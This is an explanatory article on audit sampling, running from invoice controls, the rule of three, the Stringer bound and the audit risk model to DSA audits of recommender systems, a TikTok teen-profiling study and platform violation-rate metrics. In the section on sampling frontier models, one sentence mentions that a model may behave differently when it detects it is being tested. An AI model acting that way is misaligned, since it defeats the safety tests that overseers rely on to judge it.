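# Audit sampling for recommender systems and frontier AI models

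## What an audit sample is supposed to establish

Audit sampling means checking some of the items in a large collection to draw a conclusion about all of them. Accountants use it on company books, which can record millions of transactions a year. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's edition of a standard that auditors use in much of the world, defines it as testing fewer than all of the items, with every item having some chance of selection. Without that chance, the auditor would have no grounds for a conclusion about the untested items.

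The same reasoning now applies to software. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The audit must cover, among other things, the recommender system, the software that selects and orders the content each user sees. Developers, governments and outside researchers also test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for unsafe behaviour. Auditors and testers all want to know a rate, such as the share of a company's invoices that are wrong, of a platform's feeds that break a rule, or of a model's answers that are unsafe.

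### The vocabulary, on a pile of invoices

Suppose a company paid 40,000 invoices last year, and its rules require a second employee to approve each one before payment. An auditor wants to know how often this didn't happen. The 40,000 payments are the population, meaning everything the conclusion is about. The list the auditor works from, perhaps an export from the payments ledger, is the sampling frame.

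The frame should match the population, but often it doesn't. If a subsidiary paid 1,500 of the invoices from an account that never reached the ledger, no sample from the ledger, however large, will contain any of them. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Someone looking for unrecorded debts has to sample from another source, such as the payments the company made after the year ended.

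A deviation is an item that fails the criterion, which here means a payment without a second approval, even if the bill was genuine and the amount correct. According to the PCAOB, a missing approval need not produce an error in the accounts, so errors should be rarer than deviations. The number of "wrong" invoices therefore depends on whether "wrong" means unapproved or incorrect. IAASA expects auditors to decide beforehand what they are counting, so that they include every relevant failure and nothing else. Under its standard, an item also counts as a deviation if the auditor can't test it by the planned method or a suitable substitute, for example because the paperwork is lost.

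The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate the auditor can accept and still give a favourable conclusion. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less where the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has little other evidence, and 10% or more where other tests also provide evidence. On 40,000 invoices, 5% allows 2,000 unapproved payments, though most of those payments may still be valid.

Materiality concerns the size of the error, and the materiality threshold is the size beyond which the audit conclusion would change. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget, sets its threshold at 2% of spending. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the Court used a random sample to estimate that 3.8% of a €130.8 billion population of 2025 spending broke the rules. That is roughly €5 billion, against a threshold of about €2.6 billion, and the Court gave an adverse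 opinion for the seventh year in a row.

Such an estimate has a margin of error. According to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*, the 2024 figure of 3.6% was the midpoint of a range from 2.6% to 4.6%. The whole range lies above 2%, so the verdict did not depend on the exact estimate. The European Commission uses a different method to measure errors and gets different results, which the Court regards as minimum figures.

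No sample can rule out error altogether, so the auditor offers reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence in the conclusion. The PCAOB justifies accepting this uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could cause. If the harm would be too great, the only alternative is to check every item.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose an auditor draws 100 invoices at random and uses a crude rule that the company passes if no more than 5 of them lack approval. If the true rate is 8%, which is 3,200 bad payments and well over the tolerable 5%, the sample will still contain 5 or fewer deviations about 18% of the time, and the company will pass. This error is called incorrect acceptance. If the true rate is 3%, which is below the tolerable rate, the sample will contain 6 or more deviations about 8% of the time, and the company will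 fail. This error is called incorrect rejection.

The PCAOB treats the two mistakes very differently. After an incorrect rejection, the auditor does more work, which the company probably pays for, and the extra evidence ordinarily leads to the right answer. Incorrect acceptance damages the audit itself, because nobody has a reason to recheck a clean result. Investors and lenders, who had no part in choosing the sample, bear the loss from relying on the accounts.

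This asymmetry also applies to software, though the errors affect different people. If a platform wrongly passes a check on the protection of children, children may be harmed. If it wrongly fails, the company faces unnecessary repairs and perhaps a regulator's attention. A wrongly passed AI model can hurt people who have never used it, while wrongly failing one delays its developer and deprives would-be users of any benefit it would have brought them. An auditor will therefore usually want a stricter rule than the crude one above. The usual one compares the tolerable rate with an upper limit, which is the highest deviation rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level.

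A larger sample reduces both risks, but an auditor who misreads the documents or applies the wrong test could still reach a false conclusion, even after examining all 40,000 invoices. Auditors call this non-sampling risk, and it is greater when the items are videos or conversations that someone has to interpret.

### How a recommender system produces a feed

Unlike an invoice, which exists before the auditor arrives, a feed is created only when a user opens the app. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, describe the usual stages of producing one. Automated moderation first removes or demotes content that breaks the platform's terms. Candidate generation then narrows an enormous stock of content to a manageable number of items. YouTube's engineers have described retrieving a few hundred videos this way, by matching topics or finding videos that people often watch together.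 A ranking system then scores and sorts the candidates.

The score depends largely on predicted engagement: how likely this user is to watch to the end, press "like", comment or skip. The company decides how much weight each of these gets. Facebook, for example, once gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Suppose post A has a 60% chance of a like and a 2% chance of an emoji reaction, and post B has 30% and 12%. With equal weights, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.42, so A ranks first. With reactions weighted five times as much as likes, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.90, so B ranks first, although neither the posts nor the user has changed. Critics blamed Facebook's weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and the company eventually backed away from it.

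Feeds are personalised because the predictions draw on each user's own record: what they watched and for how long, what they skipped or blocked, their age, and sometimes whom they follow. Two people who open the app at the same second get different feeds, and one person gets a different feed after skipping three videos. Each item an auditor checks is therefore one feed, shown to one user at one moment by one feature of the platform. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six recommendation features on YouTube, including the homepage, search and autoplay, each with its own development team and objectives.

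### How a frontier model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Besides the user's question, the text can include instructions from the company that runs the product, earlier turns of the conversation, and documents or search results. When the model works as an agent, the output can be a long series of actions on a computer.

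Because a model's answers are drawn at random, the same input can give different results. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and fulfils it the other 2%. An auditor who tries the request once will most likely record a safe answer, while one who tries it fifty times has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer. Operators can turn the randomness down, but an audit at a setting that real users never get would not test the product they use. A list of prompts with one result recorded for each doesn't establish how many of the model's answers are unsafe.

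### From a norm to a yes-or-no test

An ethical audit of a platform or model checks it against a norm such as "protect minors" or "do not profile users". The invoice rule could be checked directly, by seeing whether a second employee had approved each payment. Ethical norms can rarely be checked that way, so someone first has to turn them into a criterion that each item passes or fails.

Meßmer and Degeling propose using scenarios to make harms specific enough to test. Harm to "mental well-being" is too vague, but an auditor can test whether the timeline of a young adult in a personal crisis contains an excessive amount of material about self-harm. The scenario names the person affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved, though someone still has to decide how much material is excessive.

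The early DSA audits show that reasonable auditors can read the same rule very differently. The law bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors read that phrase. Meta's auditors took it to mean the age a user states. YouTube's auditors said they had validated that the company's systems distinguish minors from adults with reasonable accuracy. If a fourteen-year-old enters an adult's birth year and sees personalised advertisements, a check based on stated age would find no problem, but a test of classification accuracy would count the account as an error.

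The choice of criterion can also change the measured rate a lot. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on TikTok from German internet addresses for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. Three of the accounts posed as 16- or 17-year-olds interested in beauty, fitness or gaming, and TikTok showed them 2,395 videos in all. A vision-language model labelled each video as a paid advertisement, other promotion (disclosed or not), or neither, and noted its topic.

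The DSA's definition of an advertisement covers only promotion that someone pays the platform to show. An influencer's deal with a cosmetics brand falls outside it. One can therefore count as a deviation either a paid advertisement that matches the teenager's interest, or any commercial video that does. Adding up the study's counts for the three accounts gives these results:

| Videos that count as deviations | Number | Share of all videos shown | Share of the commercial videos in scope |
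|---|---|---|---|
| Paid advertisements matching the interest | 4 | 0.2% | 14.3% (of 28) |
| All commercial videos matching the interest | 221 | 9.2% | 83.4% (of 265) |

If the tolerable rate is 5% of videos shown, TikTok passes on the narrow criterion and fails on the broad one. More data would not reconcile these results, because the two criteria measure different things. The choice of denominator also matters. As a share of advertisements (last column), even the narrow criterion gives a rate above 5%, though on only 28 advertisements.

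Beauty promotions are common on TikTok and some will reach any user, so a match with a user's interest does not prove profiling. Solarova and colleagues therefore compared each account with the other teenage accounts. Among promotions outside the paid category, 92% of those shown to the beauty account concerned beauty, compared with 6% of those shown to the other two, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. For paid advertisements, they found no consistent sign of profiling and concluded that TikTok complies with the ban as written. The labels are imperfect, since two human checkers' judgments of the type of advertisement matched the model's labels in about nine cases in ten. Errors at that rate could seriously distort a count of 4 but are unlikely to account for a count of 221.

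The narrow criterion fits the current law. Given the law's purpose, there is also a good case for the broad one, and the researchers want the EU to widen its definition. A platform could fairly reply that a feed that follows a teenager's interest in gaming will show gaming promotions along with gaming clips. Statistics cannot settle this disagreement, and if an audit report gives a rate without its criterion, readers cannot tell which side the auditor took.

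### What the inference needs

An auditor can draw conclusions about 40,000 invoices from a sample of 100 only if three conditions hold. Someone must be able to list the population. The auditor must select the sample at random from that list, with a known probability for each item, because the error calculations depend on those probabilities. And the items must stay the same while the auditor checks them.

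Ledgers meet these conditions fairly well. Barring fraud, the record of an invoice paid in March will be the same in November. The list of items may have gaps, so IAASA has auditors gather evidence that it is complete. The standard also permits selection by judgment, though an auditor who does this can't use the probability calculations.

How an auditor can sample feeds depends on their access to the platform's data. A platform can log the feeds it shows, and an auditor with access to a complete log could draw a random sample from it. Outsiders usually have to create their own accounts, as in the TikTok study. Those three accounts were not a random sample of TikTok's teenage users, so the 9.2% describes what three simulated teenagers saw and does not estimate the rate for teenagers in Germany.

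Even an auditor inside the company faces the problem that a logged feed stays fixed while the system that produced it keeps changing. In their review of the DSA reports, Solarova and colleagues contrast this with financial controls, which keep working the same way unless somebody changes them. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, acknowledged that it could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes to the recommender system during the audit period. Testing with live accounts adds another difficulty because every video a test account watches influences what it sees next.

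For frontier models, the main obstacle is the lack of a suitable list to sample from. A developer could sample last month's conversations, privacy permitting, but the people who commission a safety test mostly want to know about inputs that nobody has typed yet. Test writers therefore compose or collect inputs, and their choices are largely not random. Randomness in the model's answers is a smaller problem, because an auditor can repeat a question and treat each answer as a separate draw. A given version of a model can also stay fixed, unlike a constantly retrained recommender. However, developers replace versions and rewrite the instructions around them, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

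## From a sample to a limit on the error rate

The crude rule of allowing up to 5 deviations in 100 invoices lets too many bad companies pass. Auditors get a better rule by working in the other direction. They first decide how often they are willing to pass a company whose rate is at the tolerable limit, and then find a sample size that keeps the risk that low. They call this attribute sampling, because each item either has the attribute in question (here, a missing approval) or lacks it, and the amount of money involved plays no part. It goes like this:

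1. Choose a tolerable rate, say 5%, and a confidence level, say 95%. At 95% confidence, a company whose true rate is 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing.
2. Decide how many deviations the sample may contain, and calculate the sample size. If the answer is none, the size is 59.
3. Draw that many invoices at random from the list.
4. Check each one for the second approval and count the deviations.
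5. Convert the count into an upper limit. If the limit is below 5%, the company passes.

### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Suppose the true deviation rate is p. An invoice drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. (Each draw slightly changes the mix of invoices left, but with 40,000 of them the effect is tiny.) The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper limit is the rate at which that probability has dropped to α, the risk the auditor accepts, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for p gives:

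upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 59 clean invoices, 0.05^(1/59) is about 0.9505, so the upper limit is 4.95%. With 58, the limit would be 5.03%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports the statement "below 5%" at 95% confidence.

For small p, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and apply it to samples of more than 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths has shown only that the risk is below about 3%. Cutting the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many clean cases.

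The formula doesn't include the size of the population. An auditor with 40 million invoices would also need to sample 59, and one with only 200 would still need 51. The sample-size guidance in XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the international standard, likewise describes the effect of population size as negligible unless the population is small. The probability of drawing a bad invoice depends on the share of invoices that are bad, so a sample of 59 can be enough even when it is a tiny fraction of the total.

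An upper limit is a rate the auditor has failed to rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. Multiplying 4.95% by 40,000 gives 1,980 unapproved payments, but a company that budgeted for that many would be treating the limit as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire when someone uses them in later calculations. The PCAOB treats the sample's own rate as the best estimate, but here that is zero, which isn't a safe planning figure either. The alternative is to start from a prior, a judgement of how plausible each possible rate was before the sample, and update it using the sample. The choice of prior matters a lot. After 59 clean invoices, two standard "neutral" priors give average rates of 1.6% and 0.8%. The paper therefore argues for priors that use whatever the analyst knows.

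If the sample does contain deviations, the auditor looks for the rate at which a count that low or lower would have probability α. This rate has no simple formula, but any statistics package can compute it. One deviation in 59 gives an upper limit of 7.8%, so the company fails.

The PCAOB's own example is looser. For a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60, the PCAOB says the auditor may accept a result of no deviations and may regard two or more as too risky. It doesn't address exactly one deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would have at most one deviation about 19% of the time, so an auditor who accepted a single deviation would have roughly 81% confidence instead of 95%.

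### How often good companies fail

The 59-item plan protects well against incorrect acceptance, but it also fails a great many companies that deserve to pass. Statisticians describe a plan by its operating characteristic, which gives the probability of acceptance for each true share of defective items (*Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*). The table compares the 59-item plan with a larger one that tolerates a few deviations.

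| True deviation rate | Chance of passing: 59 items, no deviations allowed | Chance of passing: 181 items, up to 4 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | over 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 3% | 17% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A company with a 1% rate, a fifth of the auditor's limit, fails the smaller test about 45% of the time. Both plans are equally strict at 5%, but the larger one is better at distinguishing a 1% rate from a 5% rate, though it costs three times as much. An auditor who expects almost no deviations can reasonably choose the sample of 59, but failing that test is weak evidence that the company's rate exceeds 5%.

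### Factories got there first

Engineers in the Bell telephone system worked out much of this in the 1920s for deliveries of manufactured parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) wanted to accept or refuse whole lots without testing every piece. They defined the "consumer's risk" as the chance of passing a lot whose defect rate is exactly the tolerable rate, which corresponds to an auditor's risk of incorrect acceptance. Many combinations of sample size and permitted defects keep that risk at a given level, so they chose the one that needed the least inspection, assuming that inspectors would check every piece of any lot that failed. For lots of 1,000 with a tolerable rate of 5%, a usual rate of 1% and a 10% risk, they chose a sample of 130 with up to 3 defects allowed.

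The plan with the smallest sample often doesn't require the least inspection overall. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, considered lots of 1,000 pieces with a tolerable defect rate of 3% and a usual rate of 0.45%. A plan that samples 75 pieces and allows no defects would refuse 28.7% of lots at the usual rate. Because inspectors check every piece in a refused lot, they would examine 340 pieces per lot on average. Sampling 170 pieces and allowing 2 defects would refuse only 4.2% of these lots and lower the average to 205. Auditors who always plan for a sample with no failures might reduce their total work by taking a larger sample and allowing a few, at least where following up a failure is expensive.

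The 1929 method fixed the consumer's risk in advance, and the "producer's risk" of refusing a good lot then depended on cost. A later and very common approach fixes both risks. One chooses a good rate and a bad rate, sets the acceptable risk of error at each, and solves for the sample. The 181-item plan in the table is the smallest that keeps both risks below 5%, with 1% as the good rate and 5% as the bad rate. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, identifies this approach with hypothesis testing and objects to it unless the two risks depend on the size of the lot and the other circumstances. The objection makes sense, because wrongly accepting a lot of a million pieces does more damage than wrongly accepting a lot of a hundred.

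Wartime purchasing spread these methods, and according to Quality Magazine (2026) the current international standard descends from the American military's MIL-STD 105. Its third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaced the 1999 edition. It is designed to give good lots a high chance of acceptance and bad lots as low a chance as practicable. Part of its protection comes from switching rules, under which the inspector moves to a stricter plan or stops accepting lots on the basis of samples if quality deteriorates, and may take smaller samples or skip some lots if quality stays high.

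ISO intends these plans for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. A yearly audit of a company that has changed its systems since last year is closer to inspecting an isolated lot, so an auditor who used a plan from the ISO tables would lose the protection of the switching rules.

### What auditing standards demand, and what firms do

Auditing standards do not require any of this mathematics. XRB's standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, uses the term "statistical sampling" only when the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. Any other approach is non-statistical, however large the sample. The standard leaves the choice between them to the auditor's judgement. The PCAOB also accepts both, and expects a properly designed non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient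 statistical one, or larger. That is sensible, but a sample of the right size can still be biased.

The bias could come from what auditors call haphazard selection, in which someone picks items without a system while trying not to favour any. XRB prohibits it for statistical sampling and permits it otherwise. Suppose a tenth of the invoices are badly filed, and approval is missing from half of those and from 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is 5.9%, and a random sample of 59 would have less than a 3% chance of containing no errors. An auditor who unconsciously takes the invoices that are easy to find is sampling only from the well-filed ones, and has a 55% chance of finding no errors.

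Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked the national offices of the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms how they sample. For tests of controls such as the approval rule, half used statistical sampling. Five of the six permitted haphazard selection, and only one of those five said it compensated with a larger sample. Random selection takes a moment in a spreadsheet, so there seems to be little reason to select haphazardly when the company has a list of the items.

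The firms nearly always planned for zero deviations. Most worked at 90% to 95% confidence with tolerable rates between 5% and 10%, which implies samples of 22 to 59 items. An auditor can conclude that a control works from a sample at either end of that range. But 22 clean items, meaning items with no deviations, only show that the deviation rate is below 10% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is 12.7%. One firm went as low as 60% confidence, at which nine clean items would rule out a rate of 10%. Christensen and colleagues caution that firms also gather other evidence, so a small sample doesn't necessarily mean a weak audit. However, a reader who isn't told the sample size can't work out how much the sample contributed.

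Two firms said that a team that found a deviation could double the sample and still pass the control if it found no more. Doubling the sample gives the team a second look at the data, which changes the risks. Another firm usually moved on to other tests, reasoning that a larger sample would probably contain more deviations.

These policies are about a decade old, but the standards behind them have changed little. In August 2026 the IAASB, the international board that writes the auditing standards, opened a consultation on revising three related standards on evidence and responses to risk, but not the sampling standard (*Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*).

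### Trust in controls and the size of the sample

The consumer's risk answers a limited question: if a lot is bad, how likely is it to pass? Dodge and Romig acknowledged in 1929 that a buyer would rather know what share of the accepted lots are bad. But that depends on how often the producer submits bad lots, and they left it out because nobody could rely on knowing it. Accountants put it back in, with a formula known as the audit risk model:

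audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise without any safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. The auditor assesses inherent and control risk, decides what audit risk is acceptable, and calculates how much detection risk the tests may carry.

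Suppose the auditor now checks the invoices for wrong amounts. An error rate of 5% would be material, and the acceptable audit risk is 5%. If the auditor assumes the worst about inherent risk and places no trust in the approval rule, inherent risk and control risk are both 100%. Detection risk can then be at most 5%, and the auditor needs 59 clean invoices. If the auditor thinks the approvals would stop a material problem half the time, control risk falls to 50% and the allowed detection risk rises to 10%. Since 0.95^45 is just under 0.10, 45 clean invoices are enough. Auditors often justify that trust by first testing a sample of the approvals, and a clean result there lets them check fewer invoices.

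The PCAOB's version splits detection risk into one factor for the sample and another for further tests, such as comparing this year's spending with what one would expect from last year's. In its worked example, control risk is 50% and the other tests have a 30% chance of missing the error, so the sample may carry a 33% risk of incorrect acceptance. On the invoices, that takes 22 clean items. If the control risk were 10%, the product of those two risks would already be 3%, and the auditor might not need a sample at all. One firm surveyed by Christensen and colleagues accepts as little as 30% confidence in tests of account balances when the other evidence is good, which would mean seven items on the invoices.

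### The objection to multiplying risks

Critics have two complaints about the model. The first, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000), is that multiplying the risks implies that they are independent, and the result can be biased if they aren't. They probably aren't, because a disorganised company is likely both to make more errors and to have weaker checks. Suppose that half of an auditor's clients are disorganised, with inherent and control risks of 80% each, and the other half are careful, with 20% each. Multiplying the averages gives 50% × 50% = 25%. The true figure is the average of 64% (80% × 80%) and 4% (20% × 20%), which is 34%. An auditor who sets detection risk at 20% to reach an audit risk of 5% would therefore have an actual audit risk of 6.8%.

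The second complaint is that nobody measures the inputs. *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches*, a thesis on the history of the method, reports the criticism that the components are complex, interdependent and difficult to assess. Even the approval sample doesn't measure control risk. It can show that a second employee signed nearly every invoice, but not whether that employee read the invoices before signing, and someone who doesn't read them won't catch errors.

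The PCAOB replies in the standard that the model is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor, and that some auditors find it useful for planning. A better answer to the first complaint is that multiplying the risks is correct, even if they are not independent, when they are defined conditionally. Control risk is then the chance that the checks fail *given that* an error has arisen, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it *given that* the checks have failed. The PCAOB defines its detection factors this way, although the same appendix later refers to "these independent risks". Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) points out that the model works only if auditors assess the components in relation to each other.

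That seems to answer the independence objection for an auditor who assesses each client carefully, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. If the control risk in the example is really 100%, a sample of 45 leaves an audit risk of 10%, twice what the auditor intended, and the auditor can't tell from the invoices. It's fair to call the model a planning aid, but the auditor still tests fewer invoices because of it, even if the estimate of control risk was only a feeling.

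The model also doesn't give the chance that a clean report is wrong, which is what its reader wants to know. If 50 of 100 companies have a material problem that their own controls missed, and the detection risk is 10%, then five of those 50 pass and the audit risk is 5%. If the other 50 companies all pass, 5 of the 55 clean reports are wrong, or 9%. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) contrasts the multiplicative model of the US and UK with a Canadian model of posterior risk, the risk that remains once the evidence is in. Posterior risk is more useful to an investor, but it depends just as heavily on the guess that half the companies had a problem.

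### A limit on the wrong population

All of these calculations apply only to the items on the list. Suppose the ledger lacks the subsidiary's 1,500 invoices. The auditor draws 59 from the 38,500 that remain, finds no errors and reports an upper limit of 4.95%. That limit is right for the ledger, but if nobody approved any of the subsidiary's payments, the rate across all 40,000 could be as high as 8.5%.

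In general, if a share m of the population is missing and U is the upper limit on the error rate for the rest, the worst-case error rate for the whole population is (1 − m) × U + m. With 3.75% of the invoices missing, as here, the auditor would need 230 clean items from the ledger to keep the worst case below 5%. With 5% missing, the worst case could not fall below 5% even if the auditor checked every invoice in the ledger and found no errors.

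The limit also rises when auditors miss deviations. Dodge and Romig's 1941 tables assume that inspectors never overlook a defect. If an auditor misses one deviation in five, 59 invoices that appear clean support a limit of about 6.2% instead of 4.95%.

The formula's result doesn't reflect any of this, because its only inputs are the sample size, the number of deviations and the confidence level. Fifty-nine clean invoices give the same 4.95% limit whether or not the ledger they came from is complete.

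## Sampling in proportion to money or to views

Attribute sampling gives a $90 stationery bill the same chance of selection as a $900,000 building contract. That works for counting missing approvals, but an auditor estimating how many dollars are misstated could draw 60 invoices and miss every large one. Monetary unit sampling makes this less likely by giving each dollar in the ledger, instead of each invoice, an equal chance of selection. The auditor checks the whole invoice that each selected dollar belongs to, so a $50,000 invoice is fifty times as likely to be checked as a $1,000 one.

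### Sixty dollars out of ten million

Suppose the ledger adds up to $10 million and the auditor can tolerate $500,000 of overstatement. At 95% confidence, and expecting no errors, the auditor proceeds like this:

1. Divide the tolerable amount by 3, the same factor as in the rule of three. The result, about $166,667, is the sampling interval.
2. Divide the ledger total by the interval, which gives 60 selections.
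3. Pick a random starting point within the first interval, and from there take every 166,667th dollar.
4. Check the invoices that contain those dollars.

An invoice for $1,000 has a 0.6% chance of selection, and one for $50,000 has a 30% chance. Any invoice of $166,667 or more is certain to be selected. If all the selected invoices are correct, the upper limit on the overstatement is three intervals, or $500,000, and the ledger passes.

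Now suppose that one of them is in the books at $20,000 but should be $12,000. It is overstated by 40%, a fraction that auditors call the taint. Each selected dollar stands for one interval, so the best estimate of the total overstatement is 40% of $166,667, or about $66,700. For the upper limit, auditors often use the Stringer bound, which the accountant Kenneth Stringer devised. More precisely than above, the limit is 2.996 intervals for a clean sample and 4.744 for a sample with one completely false invoice. A false invoice therefore adds 1.748 intervals, and one that is 40% wrong adds 40% of that:

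upper limit = (2.996 + 0.40 × 1.748) × $166,667 ≈ $616,000

If there are more errors, the auditor ranks them from the largest taint to the smallest and gives each a slightly smaller multiplier than the one before. The second error, for example, adds its taint times 1.552 intervals.

The limit of $616,000 is above the tolerable $500,000, so the auditor can't accept the ledger on this evidence. But the sample has only failed to rule out an overstatement above $500,000, and the best estimate is still $66,700. HighBond's audit software guide, *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, goes too far in telling users to conclude in such a case that the amounts are "materially misstated". An auditor who had expected one error of this size could have planned for it by making 74 selections instead of 60.

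### What mathematicians have proved about the bound

If every error in the sample is total, the Stringer bound is the ordinary upper limit for a count, which has been proved valid. Treating a partial error as a total one is also safe, because it can only overstate the error. In the example, this would give a limit of about $791,000.

The difficulty arises when partial errors are counted as partial. The bound is supposed to be at least as high as the true overstatement in 95% of samples. De Jager, Pap and van Zuijlen wrote in *Facts, phantasies, and a new proposal concerning the stringer bound* (1997) that there was no known rigorous proof of this, although nobody had found a counterexample until 1994. In practice the bound tends to be too high. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga call it too conservative in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (2020), so auditors who use it will fail some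 ledgers that deserve to pass. They also reject the textbook alternative based on the bell curve, because errors in accounts are usually very skewed, with most invoices having none and a few having large ones.

A more practical weakness is that the method rarely finds items recorded at too low a value. A $100,000 bill recorded at $1,000 has a 0.6% chance of selection, and an unrecorded bill has no chance. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* therefore recommends the method for data with few errors, more overstatements than understatements, and no items of zero value. The method suits audits of money that customers owe the company, because a dishonest manager would want to overstate it.

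### Views in place of dollars

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, define the quantity to be estimated as a weighted average. They multiply each item's share of the total value by the fraction of that item that is wrong, then add up the results. The same calculation works for feeds if views replace dollars. Each post's weight is its share of all views, and the "fraction wrong" is 1 if the post breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The paper's method also updates the limit after each item, so the auditor can stop early.

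For example, a small platform might have 10,000 posts with a million views in total. A hundred of the posts break a rule, and each of those gets 1,000 views. The other 9,900 posts share the remaining 900,000 views, or about 91 each.

| What the auditor samples | Share that breaks the rule | Chance that a sample of 59 contains no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1% | 55% |
| Views | 10% | 0.2% |

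With a tolerable rate of 5%, the platform passes if the auditor samples posts and fails if the auditor samples views. Both rates are correct, but the rate for posts measures what people upload, while the rate for views measures what people see, which depends heavily on the recommender system. An auditor of the recommender should therefore usually prefer views. Comparing the two rates also shows that the bad posts here get eleven times as many views each as the good ones. The recommender may be promoting them, though users could also be searching for or sharing them.

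Facebook adopted this reasoning early. *Hard Questions* (Facebook, 2018) argues that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty minutes. Facebook (2019) explained that a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post with one view.

### What the platforms publish

YouTube's metric is the "violative view rate", the estimated percentage of video views that go to videos breaking its Community Guidelines. It fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. The metric excludes spam and live broadcasts, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. The rate also depends on the rules, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that it rose slightly when YouTube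 tightened its gambling policy in early 2025.

Meta estimates the "prevalence" of each type of violation on Facebook and Instagram from a sample of content views. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the metric as the share of all content views in which people saw something that breaks the policy in question. It covers the parts of the two services that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, much as an auditor does after testing a sample that contains no errors.

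Snap, the company behind Snapchat, also publishes a "violative view rate", but Snap's *Transparency Report Glossary* limits it to views of content that users reported or that Snap acted on itself. Views of violations that nobody noticed count as harmless. The rate of about 0.01% in Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) is therefore not comparable with YouTube's, and it is published without a margin of error. For false information the rate is 0.00000%, although users reported it 795,267 times in six months. Most of those reports may have been mistaken, but a platform that overlooked false information would get the same result.

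Snap's other metric, "Policy Violating Prevalence", does use a random sample. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) describes it as the rate of violating content among sampled Public Stories, the posts that anyone can watch, but does not specify whether widely watched stories are more likely to be sampled. Snap also measured how common self-harm content was in 2023 and 2025, but blacked out the results in its public risk assessment, so outsiders cannot judge the rate or its precision.

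A platform can miss most violations even when they make up a low share of views. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* describes leaked documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the company could act on only about 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed such claims and pointed to the low prevalence of hate speech, meaning its share of all views. Both could be true, because the researchers were estimating how much of the hate speech Facebook could act on, not how often users saw it.

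The margins of error that YouTube and Meta publish cover only random sampling error. In late 2025, Meta's estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The ranges don't overlap, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. When violations are rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless view in a thousand, a true rate of 0.10% will appear as 0.20%.

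### Looking harder where violations are likely

When one view in a thousand breaks a rule, a simple random sample consists almost entirely of harmless views. Platforms can do better with stratified sampling. They divide the views into groups, or strata, sample each group separately, and weight each group's result by its share of all views.

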